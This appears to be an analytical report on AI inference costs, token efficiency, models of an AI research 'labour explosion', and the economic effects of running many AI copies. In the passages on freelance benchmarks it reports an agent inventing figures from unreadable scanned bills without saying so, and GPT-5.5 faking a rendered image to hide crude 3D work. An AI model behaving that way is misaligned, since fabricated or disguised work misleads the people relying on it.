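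On tasks that a model already does reliably, more reasoning is mostly waste. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested coding agents on five tasks at several levels of effort. On four, the agents almost always succeeded at every level. The main exception was a task that gave agents the original bug report, where success rose from 47% at low effort to 99% at high effort. At 47%, a success takes 2.1 attempts on average, so high effort saves tokens if it uses less than about 2.1 times as many per attempt. Better instructions worked just as well, since agents given ten versions of the report that had more structure succeeded 99.6% of the time overall.

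Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success, but running them in parallel wastes tokens. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance, running four at once gives a 94% chance of at least one success and a faster result. But it takes 4.3 attempts per completed task on average, compared with two when the operator runs them one at a time and stops at the first success. If the model can't do the task at all, every attempt is wasted. Token use also varies between runs of the same task, by up to 30-fold in research cited by Nexithon Technologies' *AI Agents Broke the Token Bill* (2026).

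Most of the tokens that agents use are text they have already read. Business Standard's *Tokens to usage* reports that an agent can use ten to a hundred times as many tokens on a task as a chatbot, and that the final output may account for only 5–15% of them. The agent needs the earlier text to continue its work, but if the model rereads all of it at every turn, doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the input tokens.

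Chip time is a better basis for r than a raw token count, which overstates r because the chips don't have to process cached text again. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, cached input made up 90% of tokens at low effort and 94% at maximum effort. At Kimi K3's list prices, it accounted for only 27% and 38% of the cost, since a cached token costs about a fiftieth as much as an output token.

Using several agents on one task is productive if they divide the work, but they waste tokens when they repeat it. Even when they divide it, each agent uses tokens to read background information and report to the others. Nexithon Technologies cites an experiment with six models in which changing only the software that coordinated the work cut the cost per task by 41%. If the agents succeeded as often as before, at least that share of the original spending was unnecessary.

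Checking can make AI work more useful even though the same chips do less of it. Suppose a check adds 30% to the tokens used per task and cuts the error rate from 20% to 5%. Tokens per correct result rise by about 9%, so the same chips produce slightly fewer correct results. The check is still worthwhile for payroll or medical records, but probably not for first drafts.

### Tokens and prices per task

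Measuring r requires holding task difficulty and result quality constant. METR (2026) distinguishes between reporting the score an agent reaches when more spending no longer helps much and reporting the spending it needs to reach a chosen score. Only the second holds quality constant, and it gives no finite number for a model that can't reach that score.

Tokens per task can fall quickly at a fixed score. On FrontierMath, output tokens fell from 43 million with o4-mini to 5 million with GPT-5.2, an r of about 0.12 in eight months. Epoch AI also notes that Anthropic substantially shortened Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. These are individual cases, and other new models use more tokens. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Fable 5.1 costs $3.69 per task on a standard set of tests, up from $3.14 for Fable 5, even though Anthropic cut one of its caching charges by 75%. It attributes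 the increase to more expensive answers and reasoning.

Models of similar ability also differ widely in how many tokens they use per task. *How much intelligence does a dollar actually buy?* (2026), on the personal website The Brooks Review, compares them using scores and token counts from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Score | Output tokens per task | Price per million output tokens | Output cost per task |
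|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 37,000 | $25 | $0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 26,000 | $30 | $0.78 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 48,000 | $15 | $0.72 |

Kimi K3's tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it uses 1.8 times as many per task, so each task costs only 7% less. These costs exclude input tokens. The token counts are approximate because The Brooks Review divided published totals by an inferred number of tasks.

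*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on the cost of reaching a fixed score. It tracks the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and finds that the cost fell 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. These declines reflect any change in tokens per answer, but also cheaper hardware and thinner margins, so efficiency alone must have improved by less.

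The price of a given level of performance falls more slowly over time, from a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition removes it. If a chip freeze also slowed the arrival of new capabilities, more of the capabilities in use would be older ones, and the slower rate would better predict how fast prices fall.

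In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) studied the wider market using 21,024 list prices and an estimate of each model's capability. At constant capability, the price per token fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but it did not fall in the last seven months of that period. To estimate the price per completed task, Zhu multiplied each model's price by the output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The result depends on the number of months compared.

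| Months compared at a time | Period covered | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | September 2025 – July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| 13 | March – July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |
| All | April 2025 – July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |

All three intervals include zero, and the November 2026 version of the paper withdraws an earlier result on the price per task. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 13-fold decline.

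None of these studies follows ordinary office work over time. OpenRouter's study of 100 trillion tokens of real use, which Epoch AI cites, found averages of about 6,000 input and 800 output tokens per request. A request is one step of an agent's task, so these averages don't measure how many tokens a finished task takes.

### Whether high costs at the frontier persist

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI progress increasingly depends on spending more each time someone uses a model. His *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) describes a shift from adding computing power in the first stage of training to adding it when running models. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he points out that the well-known trend towards longer tasks does not account for their cost.

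In February 2026 Epoch AI responded to two of Ord's claims. The first is that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so users must pay for those outputs every time. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but running the model adds a cost with every use.

Ord also claims that reinforcement learning itself brings poor returns. In OpenAI's results for o1, increasing this training 100-fold raised the mathematics score from about 33% to 66%. Increasing the computation per answer 100-fold raised the score by roughly twice as much. Matching that larger gain through training would take two 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times as much training.

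Epoch AI accepts that newly possible tasks often need more steps and can be expensive at first, but disputes that they stay expensive. Ord's cost data cover only models that were the best available when released, so they can't show how cheaply later models do the same work. If a job cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it and costs fell tenfold a year, it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI also considers the figure of 10,000 unreliable, because it comes from a few points on a chart without numbers on one axis, and better training methods can improve the returns.

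Roodman and Bye's later results support Epoch AI's view on benchmark questions. Ord's concern still applies to anyone who always wants the best model, because the cost of record-setting benchmark runs has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small distilled models, which tend to be more brittle, and that some abilities may need a minimum model size. Costs on long, open-ended jobs could therefore fall more slowly.

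A chip freeze would slow progress at the frontier, giving cheaper models more time to catch up, as Epoch AI expects them to. But if larger training runs could no longer improve models much, developers would depend mainly on longer reasoning and repeated attempts to get better results, which is what worries Ord.

### More workers or better ones

With a fixed chip stock, tokens used to improve one answer are unavailable for another. After a 30-fold efficiency gain at constant quality over five years, the baseline racks could run 2 billion to 20 billion worker-equivalents. If users also put ten times as many tokens into each day's work, the racks could run 200 million to 2 billion, only three times the baseline. Those workers might make fewer mistakes or complete tasks that workers using fewer tokens couldn't.

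Semafor's *Why companies are penny-pinching on tokens* reports that frontier models tend to produce better results when they use more tokens, and that a 10% to 20% edge is worth the cost to some companies but perhaps not to others. Pricing also affects r, because another attempt costs the user nothing under a flat subscription. According to The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #3*, GitHub began moving its coding assistant to token-based pricing in June 2026 because a short question and an hours-long agent session had cost users about the same.

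Epoch AI expects that if demand outgrows supply, tokens from large models will become more expensive, which would push everyday users towards smaller models and leave the largest for the most valuable work. Anthropic has already reduced quotas at peak hours and encouraged use at other times. Higher prices would also discourage duplicate attempts and needlessly long reasoning, so r might fall.

In tests by Zeinali and colleagues, GLM 5.2 used $1.92 of rented chip time per professional task and produced work worth about $74 on average. Chip rents could therefore rise almost 40-fold before the average task cost as much as it was worth, though the margin would be much smaller where experts already use AI or someone has to check the results.

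## What more copies would do for AI research

AI research, unlike other professional work, can increase the number of workers that the same chips run. If automated researchers halve the computation needed per token, the chips can run twice as many researchers, and the larger group may find the next saving sooner. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because in the model behind it the number of AI workers grows while their intelligence stays the same.

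Such a loop can also die out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier from 1959. It saved time for researchers, including those designing Xerox's next copier, but the benefit to later copiers was tiny and soon faded.

### If researchers are interchangeable

The simplest model of the loop counts researchers and ignores differences between them, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Ord takes it from the economics of growth:

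**growth rate of efficiency = δ × researchers^λ ÷ efficiency^β**

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the easy ones run out.

If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, the number of researchers rises in proportion to efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies its growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ ÷ β, known as the returns to research, is greater than 1, and slows if it is less than 1.

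Chan and colleagues use this model with values averaged from historical data on three fields of AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes about 24% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since it means that doubling the research staff more than doubles progress. Ord's version of the model allows a λ of at most 1. With λ at 1 and the same returns, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The uncertainty in the returns matters more, because for two of the three fields the 90% interval includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

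MacAskill and Moorhouse's best-known estimate is that AI research effort, measured in equivalent human researchers, would grow at least 25-fold a year once it matched human effort. The estimate multiplies a tenfold annual gain in efficiency by a 2.5-fold annual increase in chips, and it doesn't depend on the loop. The table shows the figure recalculated for a fixed chip stock.

| Assumption | Growth in chips | Growth in efficiency | Growth in AI research effort |
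|---|---|---|---|
| Current trends | 2.5× | 10× | 25× |
| No new chips, efficiency trend unchanged | none | 10× | 10× |
| Training runs also stop growing | none | 3× | 3× |
| The same, with the square-root rule | none | 1.7× | 1.7× |

The second row is too optimistic because part of the tenfold gain comes from ever larger training runs. Without them, only the gain from better algorithms remains. The last row is probably the most realistic because it also assumes that the compute needed to run a model falls only with the square root of progress in training.

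Even 1.7-fold growth is fast compared with the human research workforce, which grows by at most 4% a year. But the calculation assumes that every additional AI researcher contributes as much as the last.

### The ceiling on research capacity

Tadepalli objects that the simple model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. MacAskill and Moorhouse recount a 1999 chess game in which numbers failed to replace skill. Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people, who voted on moves suggested by four world-class players.

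Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress:

1. AI can do a share a of the tasks, its task coverage. Only people can do the rest.
2. The chips supply as much labour as X human researchers would on the tasks AI can do. Better efficiency raises X.
3. L human researchers work on the tasks that AI can't do, and help with the others if AI labour is scarce.
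4. The ease of substitution, s, measures how far more work on one task makes up for too little on another. At s = 0 it doesn't help at all, and higher values make it more useful.

When the human researchers all work on tasks that AI can't do, total research capacity is:

**R = [a^(1/s) × X^(−(1−s)/s) + (1 − a)^(1/s) × L^(−(1−s)/s)]^(−s/(1−s))**

As X grows, the first term inside the brackets shrinks towards zero. What remains is the most research that L people can achieve with unlimited AI labour:

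**ceiling = L × (1 − a)^(−1/(1−s))**

Tadepalli sets s at 0.61, which makes the exponent about −2.56. If AI covers 30% of tasks, the ceiling is 0.7^(−2.56), or 2.5 times what the human researchers could do alone. At 90% coverage, it is 0.1^(−2.56), or 367 times. The table shows how quickly research capacity approaches these ceilings, in the same units.

| AI researcher-equivalents per human researcher | 30% of tasks covered | 90% of tasks covered |
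|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 11 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 207 |
| Unlimited | 2.5 | 367 |

If AI can do 30% of research tasks, going from 10 AI researchers per person to 1,000 raises total research by only 9%, because people still have to do the other 70%. Expanding what AI can do also achieves little by itself. With one AI researcher per person, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 30% to 90% increases total research by only 14%, because the same AI labour is spread across three times as many tasks. Research capacity can never exceed L + X, the total supply of labour.

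For present-capability AI, coverage can't grow, so the efficiency loop must eventually stall at the ceiling. A large developer may already be close to that ceiling. If OpenAI employs several thousand human researchers, Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million worker-equivalents at the company comes to roughly 1,000 or more per researcher. At 30% coverage, moving a tenth of them to research would bring OpenAI within a few percent of the ceiling, and further efficiency gains would then hardly speed up its research.

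The ceiling's height is much less certain than its existence. Tadepalli notes that nobody has estimated s for AI research, and takes 0.61 from a model of automation in the wider economy. He allows a range from 0 to 0.83. At 90% coverage, the ceiling is 10 times human capacity if s is 0 and about 760,000 times if s is 0.83. At 30% coverage, it ranges only from 1.4 to about 8 times.

### Can the loop sustain itself?

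If AI models keep improving, coverage can rise along with efficiency. Tadepalli asks whether both could rise fast enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more chips or human researchers. He calculates a separate measure of returns for each, and both measures must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

For efficiency, he divides its growth rate by that of research staff. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, and staff at leading developers has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms is 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Doubling all the research done so far therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep progress from slowing.

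Tadepalli estimates the growth of coverage from METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete half the time. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to better software. He then estimates how research work is spread over short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The distribution of long tasks is a weak point because he fitted it to only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours.

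Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges he considered plausible. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, only the return to efficiency fell short, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. He chose the ranges to cover the published evidence and considers the data too noisy to support a precise probability, so he warns against reading the 49% as the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration.

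Passing the test also doesn't guarantee a large acceleration. At returns of 1.07, each doubling of efficiency would speed up progress by at most about 5%. A tenfold speed-up would take about 50 doublings, or a quadrillion-fold gain in efficiency. With Chan and colleagues' values, it would take 8.5 doublings, or a 360-fold gain. If that whole gain came from shrinking Kimi K2.6, the model would have about 90 million active parameters left. The loop could run out of possible savings long before it made research much faster.

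### Why past trends may mislead

Other estimates of the returns to research vary widely, and most are based on the efficiency of training or of older kinds of software. Tadepalli compares his figure with several of them.

| Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
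| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse read the evidence as giving a roughly even chance that a software loop would accelerate.

All of these estimates predict what would happen with a fixed chip stock from progress made while the number of chips was growing. Chan and colleagues warn that some software improvements work well only in large training runs, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have depended on growing computing power. If efficiency rises only 1.7-fold a year once training runs stop growing, Tadepalli's formula gives returns of 0.64 instead of 1.07. Counting experiment chips as a research input, an alternative he considers, would lower his central estimate to 0.80. Returns at either level would make the loop fade.

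Other corrections would raise the estimates. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training and better software for using tools. More capable researchers may also contribute more than a count of them reflects. If AI chose research directions better than any person, Tadepalli's model would count this only as an efficiency gain on that task, so it can't represent an acceleration driven by superhuman judgement. The model also always leaves some research tasks to people, so it doesn't cover a world in which AI does them all. These possibilities matter much more for future systems than for additional copies of today's.

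### Experiments also need chips

Tadepalli's model uses chips only to run AI researchers. Real AI research also needs chips to test ideas, and both uses must share the fixed stock.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI developers have enough researchers but too little computing power for experiments. It quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that ten times as much computing power would make the Gemini programme about five times as fast. The article concludes that if automated researchers have no better ideas than the best human researchers, a developer should run none of them and use the chips for experiments.

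That conclusion seems too strong. By the article's guess, about 10% of a developer's computing power goes to experiments. On Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI could run about 70,000 worker-equivalents on 0.44% of its computing power. Taking that from experiments would cut the computing power available for them by 4.4% and, at the rate the Gemini researcher suggested, slow research by about 3%. The AI workers would be worthwhile if they contributed more than that, for example by writing code or catching badly designed experiments before they run. Running millions of them would be much harder to justify.

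Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. They collected staff numbers, wages and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. This suggests researchers and computing power are good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58 (anything above 1 means one can largely replace the other).

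The answer reverses if research depends on experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Under this assumption, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing. A software loop could then accelerate only if new ideas became easier to find as AI advanced, which they consider fairly implausible.

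Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter, partly because the data include only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That assumption determines the number of large experiments, so they caution that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

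Chan and colleagues suggest ways around the bottleneck, such as better methods for predicting large-scale results from small experiments. Research on inference efficiency may also need fewer large experiments than research on new capabilities. Engineers can test serving software or a new drafter on a finished model, and training small, efficient models uses little of the chip stock. On a fixed chip stock, the need for experiments therefore seems less likely to stop progress on inference efficiency than progress on capabilities.

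### Duplicated work and waiting time

Millions of AI researchers may duplicate one another's work more than a few thousand people do, especially if they are copies of one model and tend to have the same ideas. Tadepalli's equations allow for duplication, but his estimate of returns reflects human staffs that grew 2.4-fold a year. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such models mainly on growth of a few percent a year. The models may fail if the number of researchers suddenly grows far more than that, because some problems have to be solved one after another.

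Ord draws attention to how long each round of improvement takes. If a round lasts three months, about the length of a long training run, there can be only four a year, however many researchers take part. Developers can update serving software faster than that, but a new distilled model still needs time to train.

Ord also shows that the usual equations exaggerate how explosive growth must be. In both the simple model and Tadepalli's, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a particular date. If the speed of progress were instead proportional to A × log(A), where A is the level of technology, growth would still be faster than exponential but would never become infinite. A finite limit on efficiency would end either kind of growth.

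### What the laboratories report

AI already does a large share of the work at leading developers, according to company-reported figures collected by Chan and colleagues. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that AI did 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 under only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. OpenAI reports using AI assistance in nearly every part of the company, and Google reports using it in almost all work that involves writing code.

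Outsiders can't check these figures in detail. Anthropic sorted its work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one, but Tadepalli notes that it published only the totals. Chan's co-authors include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, so their article isn't an independent check either.

If Anthropic's task coverage were 26%, Tadepalli's ceiling would be about 2.2 times what Anthropic's human researchers could do alone. This is only a rough guide, because AI also helps with much of the remaining work, and the tasks it completes still need some supervision.

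The companies' figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research has become. Chan and colleagues report that the length of task AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months before. Automated research probably didn't start that speed-up, since AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's code in early 2025. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains haven't yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

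Two researchers at METR (2026) are similarly cautious in a note on their own economic model of the loop. They list data, experiments and computing power as possible bottlenecks, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most uncertain part of their model is how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as AI becomes more capable. Developers could help settle this by publishing more data. Chan and colleagues particularly want to know how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

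## What more copies would do for the wider economy

About 3.6 billion people work worldwide, so even millions of AI workers would be a small addition to the labour force. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million worker-equivalents for OpenAI in 2025 is 0.2% of the human workforce, too few to drive explosive growth even if AI could fully substitute for people. The baseline for the GB200 and GB300 racks is 65 million to 650 million worker-equivalents, or 2% to 18% of the human workforce. If efficiency rose 30-fold over five years, the same racks could run 2 billion to 20 billion, which might exceed the human workforce. Whether that would transform the economy depends on how much of the economy's work AI with today's capabilities can do.

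### Cheap labour that few have learned to use

AI workers could have a large effect on the economy partly because they can cost much less than people. By Epoch AI's figures, an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 if an engineer does it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 does. This gap gives employers a strong reason to switch to AI even if the number of AI workers never grows. Epoch AI adds that millions of AI workers could gain knowledge much faster than people if they learned from their work and shared what they learned. But it expects the broader economic effects only once AI can automate a substantial part of the economy's tasks, which GPT-5 couldn't do.

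Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, went further in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. They argued that existing training methods could automate white-collar work within about five years even if nobody invented better ones, because salaries are high enough to justify collecting training data for each kind of job. Their scenario requires AI more capable than today's, since a model trained on new data gains new skills, but it could happen on a fixed chip stock.

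Adoption also lags behind capability. Inference Magazine notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of power in the US economy until 1920. If AI spreads as slowly, most of the benefit of today's models is still to come. Better tools can also help a fixed model achieve more. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, in tests on freelance projects, an agent produced better results when a second agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would and the first agent revised it.

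### Slow institutions and permanent beginners

Slow adoption could also prevent a rapid transformation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be large but to take decades, and argue that its impact depends on how fast people, companies and laws adapt. Inference Magazine gives the example of the software company Palantir, where a team could spend almost all of an 8- to 12-week trial getting access to a customer's data. AI that did the analysis instantly would speed up only the last week.

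Patel also argues, against Douglas and Bricken, that companies haven't reorganised around AI because models can't learn on the job. A new employee becomes valuable over months by picking up context and learning from mistakes, but a model loses most of what it learns when a session ends. If he is right, an employer could run a million copies and each would still be as inexperienced as a new employee.

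Copies also share weaknesses. If ten people check a report, one may notice an error that the others missed, but ten copies of one model are more likely to all miss the same error. A job can also depend on a step that AI can't do. In Inference Magazine's example, a scientist can write a grant proposal from home but produces nothing without access to the laboratory.

### What current models can finish

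AI models' scores on professional tasks have risen quickly. When OpenAI launched GDPval in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the human expert on 47% of the 220 tasks, according to CoinGeek. In updated results, the best model did so on about 74%.

AI does much worse on whole projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a benchmark of 240 real assignments from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200, according to Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best model passed on 2.5% of projects when the index was released. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed on 15.8%.

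Both benchmarks may overstate how much of a job AI can do. Their tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't show that AI could do a whole profession's work (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*).

Success rates on the index didn't fall as projects took people longer, though we would expect them to if errors compounded over long tasks. Current models fail at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, and finish others in minutes that would take a person hours. In programming, long tasks are harder for AI, but across remote work as a whole, missing skills seem to matter more than accumulated errors.

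Low success rates also weaken the cost argument. An operator who can't tell which projects will succeed has to pay for the failures too. At a success rate of 15.8%, an attempt at a project that a person would do for $200 must cost less than about $32 to save money, not counting the cost of checking the work. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. Many attempts probably cost less than that limit, but the saving is far from guaranteed.

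AI can't yet take over the checking. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge, calibrated it on earlier models and tested it on two new ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, whereas human reviewers accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and a reviewer has to open the 3D file to notice that the actual 3D model was crude.

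*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared four agent systems with 48 freelancers on 16 tasks chosen to represent skills used in 287 US occupations. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. One agent cost $0.94 or $2.39 per task, depending on which model it ran, while people charged $24.79 on average. But the agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower. One agent that couldn't read scanned bills made up plausible figures and entered them in a spreadsheet without saying so. All the agents designed a web page that worked only on laptops, while two of the three people made theirs work on phones and tablets too. AI workers can evidently overlook the same thing even when they run different models.

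These agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates are out of date. The findings on how to divide work may stay relevant for longer. In one data analysis, an agent failed at first, but after a person found the right files, it finished 68.7% faster than a person working alone. Freelancers who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster, but those who handed over whole tasks took 17.7% longer, partly because they had to check and correct the results. The 17.7% figure is weak evidence because Wang and colleagues' percentages imply that only about three people worked that way.

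So far, AI has competed with freelancers and also changed the demand for them. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork published in November 2026, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours.

### From more code to more software

Software development is the best test of what happens when AI labour becomes plentiful, because programmers adopted AI early and record each stage of their work. They usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before the changes become part of the product.

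*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper estimates that AI raised output 1.46-fold, based on comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI and removing changes that affected everyone in the same month.

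Output rose about 12% when developers started using AI, and much of the gain came later, as they used it more. This supports the argument that a fixed model becomes more useful as people learn to work with it, but the models also improved over the same months, and He and colleagues couldn't fully separate the two effects. They also regard the company as close to a best case, with no limit on AI spending and many new projects. In code from before 2022, the gain was only 12% and not statistically significant.

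Pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The company coped mostly by relying less on human review. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, so there was no sudden drop in quality, but that measure can miss slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

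Human review therefore limits output only if a company insists on it. Other developers also seem to be giving up some review for more output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. Among the heaviest users of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

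Extra code doesn't necessarily lead to much more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share and manage code. It matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from a year earlier and compared how their output changed. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents.

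| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work needed at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so plentiful code does little to make up for scarce reviewing. If the two carry equal weight in a stage of production, doubling AI output alone raises the stage's total output by 21%, and unlimited AI output raises it by only 26%.

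The effect on users is smaller still. The number of new apps has grown in most of the four large app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. Either the extra apps aren't very good or people need more time to find them. The second explanation would fit the view that the benefits of today's models are still to come. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which could account for much of the value.

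### Number of copies or share of tasks

Tasks that only humans can do limit output however many AI workers there are. This limit, Tadepalli's ceiling, applies to the whole economy as well as to AI research. A 2025 analysis by Barnett, cited by Inference Magazine, found that 34% of tasks in a US database of occupations can be done remotely. If present-capability AI can do 15.8% of those, as on the Remote Labor Index, it covers about 5% of all tasks; if it can do 74%, as on GDPval, it covers about 25%. The table shows how much AI and 3.6 billion people would produce together, as a multiple of what the people would produce alone. It assumes an ease of substitution of 0.5, the lowest value in Inference Magazine's growth model.

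| AI workers | 5% of tasks covered | 25% covered | 34% covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 650 million | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 6.5 billion | 1.11 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| Unlimited | 1.11 | 1.78 | 2.30 |

With 65 million AI workers, increasing coverage (the share of the world's tasks that AI can do) adds nothing to output, because there are too few workers to do even 5% of those tasks. Wider coverage starts to raise output at about 190 million workers, well within the baseline range. At 5% coverage, going from 650 million to 6.5 billion workers raises output by only 1.4%, while increasing coverage from 5% to 25% with 6.5 billion workers raises it by 51%. The number of copies may therefore still limit what AI can add to the world economy today, but a gain of more than 11% would require AI that can do more kinds of work.

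In software, the number of AI workers already matters less. The baseline provides 2 to 22 AI workers for each of the world's 30 million software engineers, so the work humans still have to do is probably the tighter limit, as Demirer and colleagues found.

These figures are sensitive to the assumed ease of substitution. If it is 0.25, the most that unlimited copies could add falls from 11% to 7% at 5% coverage, and from 130% to 74% at 34% coverage. If it is above 1, the gain has no ceiling. Inference Magazine mentions an estimate of 13, based on how well the economy held up when people worked from home during the pandemic. It gives that estimate little weight because people were mostly doing the same tasks in a different place, which doesn't show that remote work can replace in-person work. Coverage is also probably lower worldwide than in the US, since more people in poorer countries do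 physical work.

### What growth models assume

Inference Magazine's growth model, published in early 2025, assumes that AI can do every task that people do on a laptop. In its three cases, AI covers between 20% and 35% of all tasks and costs $4 to $40 an hour. The model also assumes that extra workers need equipment. For example, a doctor with unlimited AI help in reading scans still needs more scanners to produce more scans.

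In the two cases Inference Magazine considers realistic, output grows by an extra 3.5% or 12.2% a year over 20 years. The magazine lowers its final estimate to an extra 3% to 9% a year because automated products become cheaper and people spend more of their income on services that are hard to automate, such as healthcare. AI with present capabilities would add less, because it can't yet do most laptop work to a professional standard.

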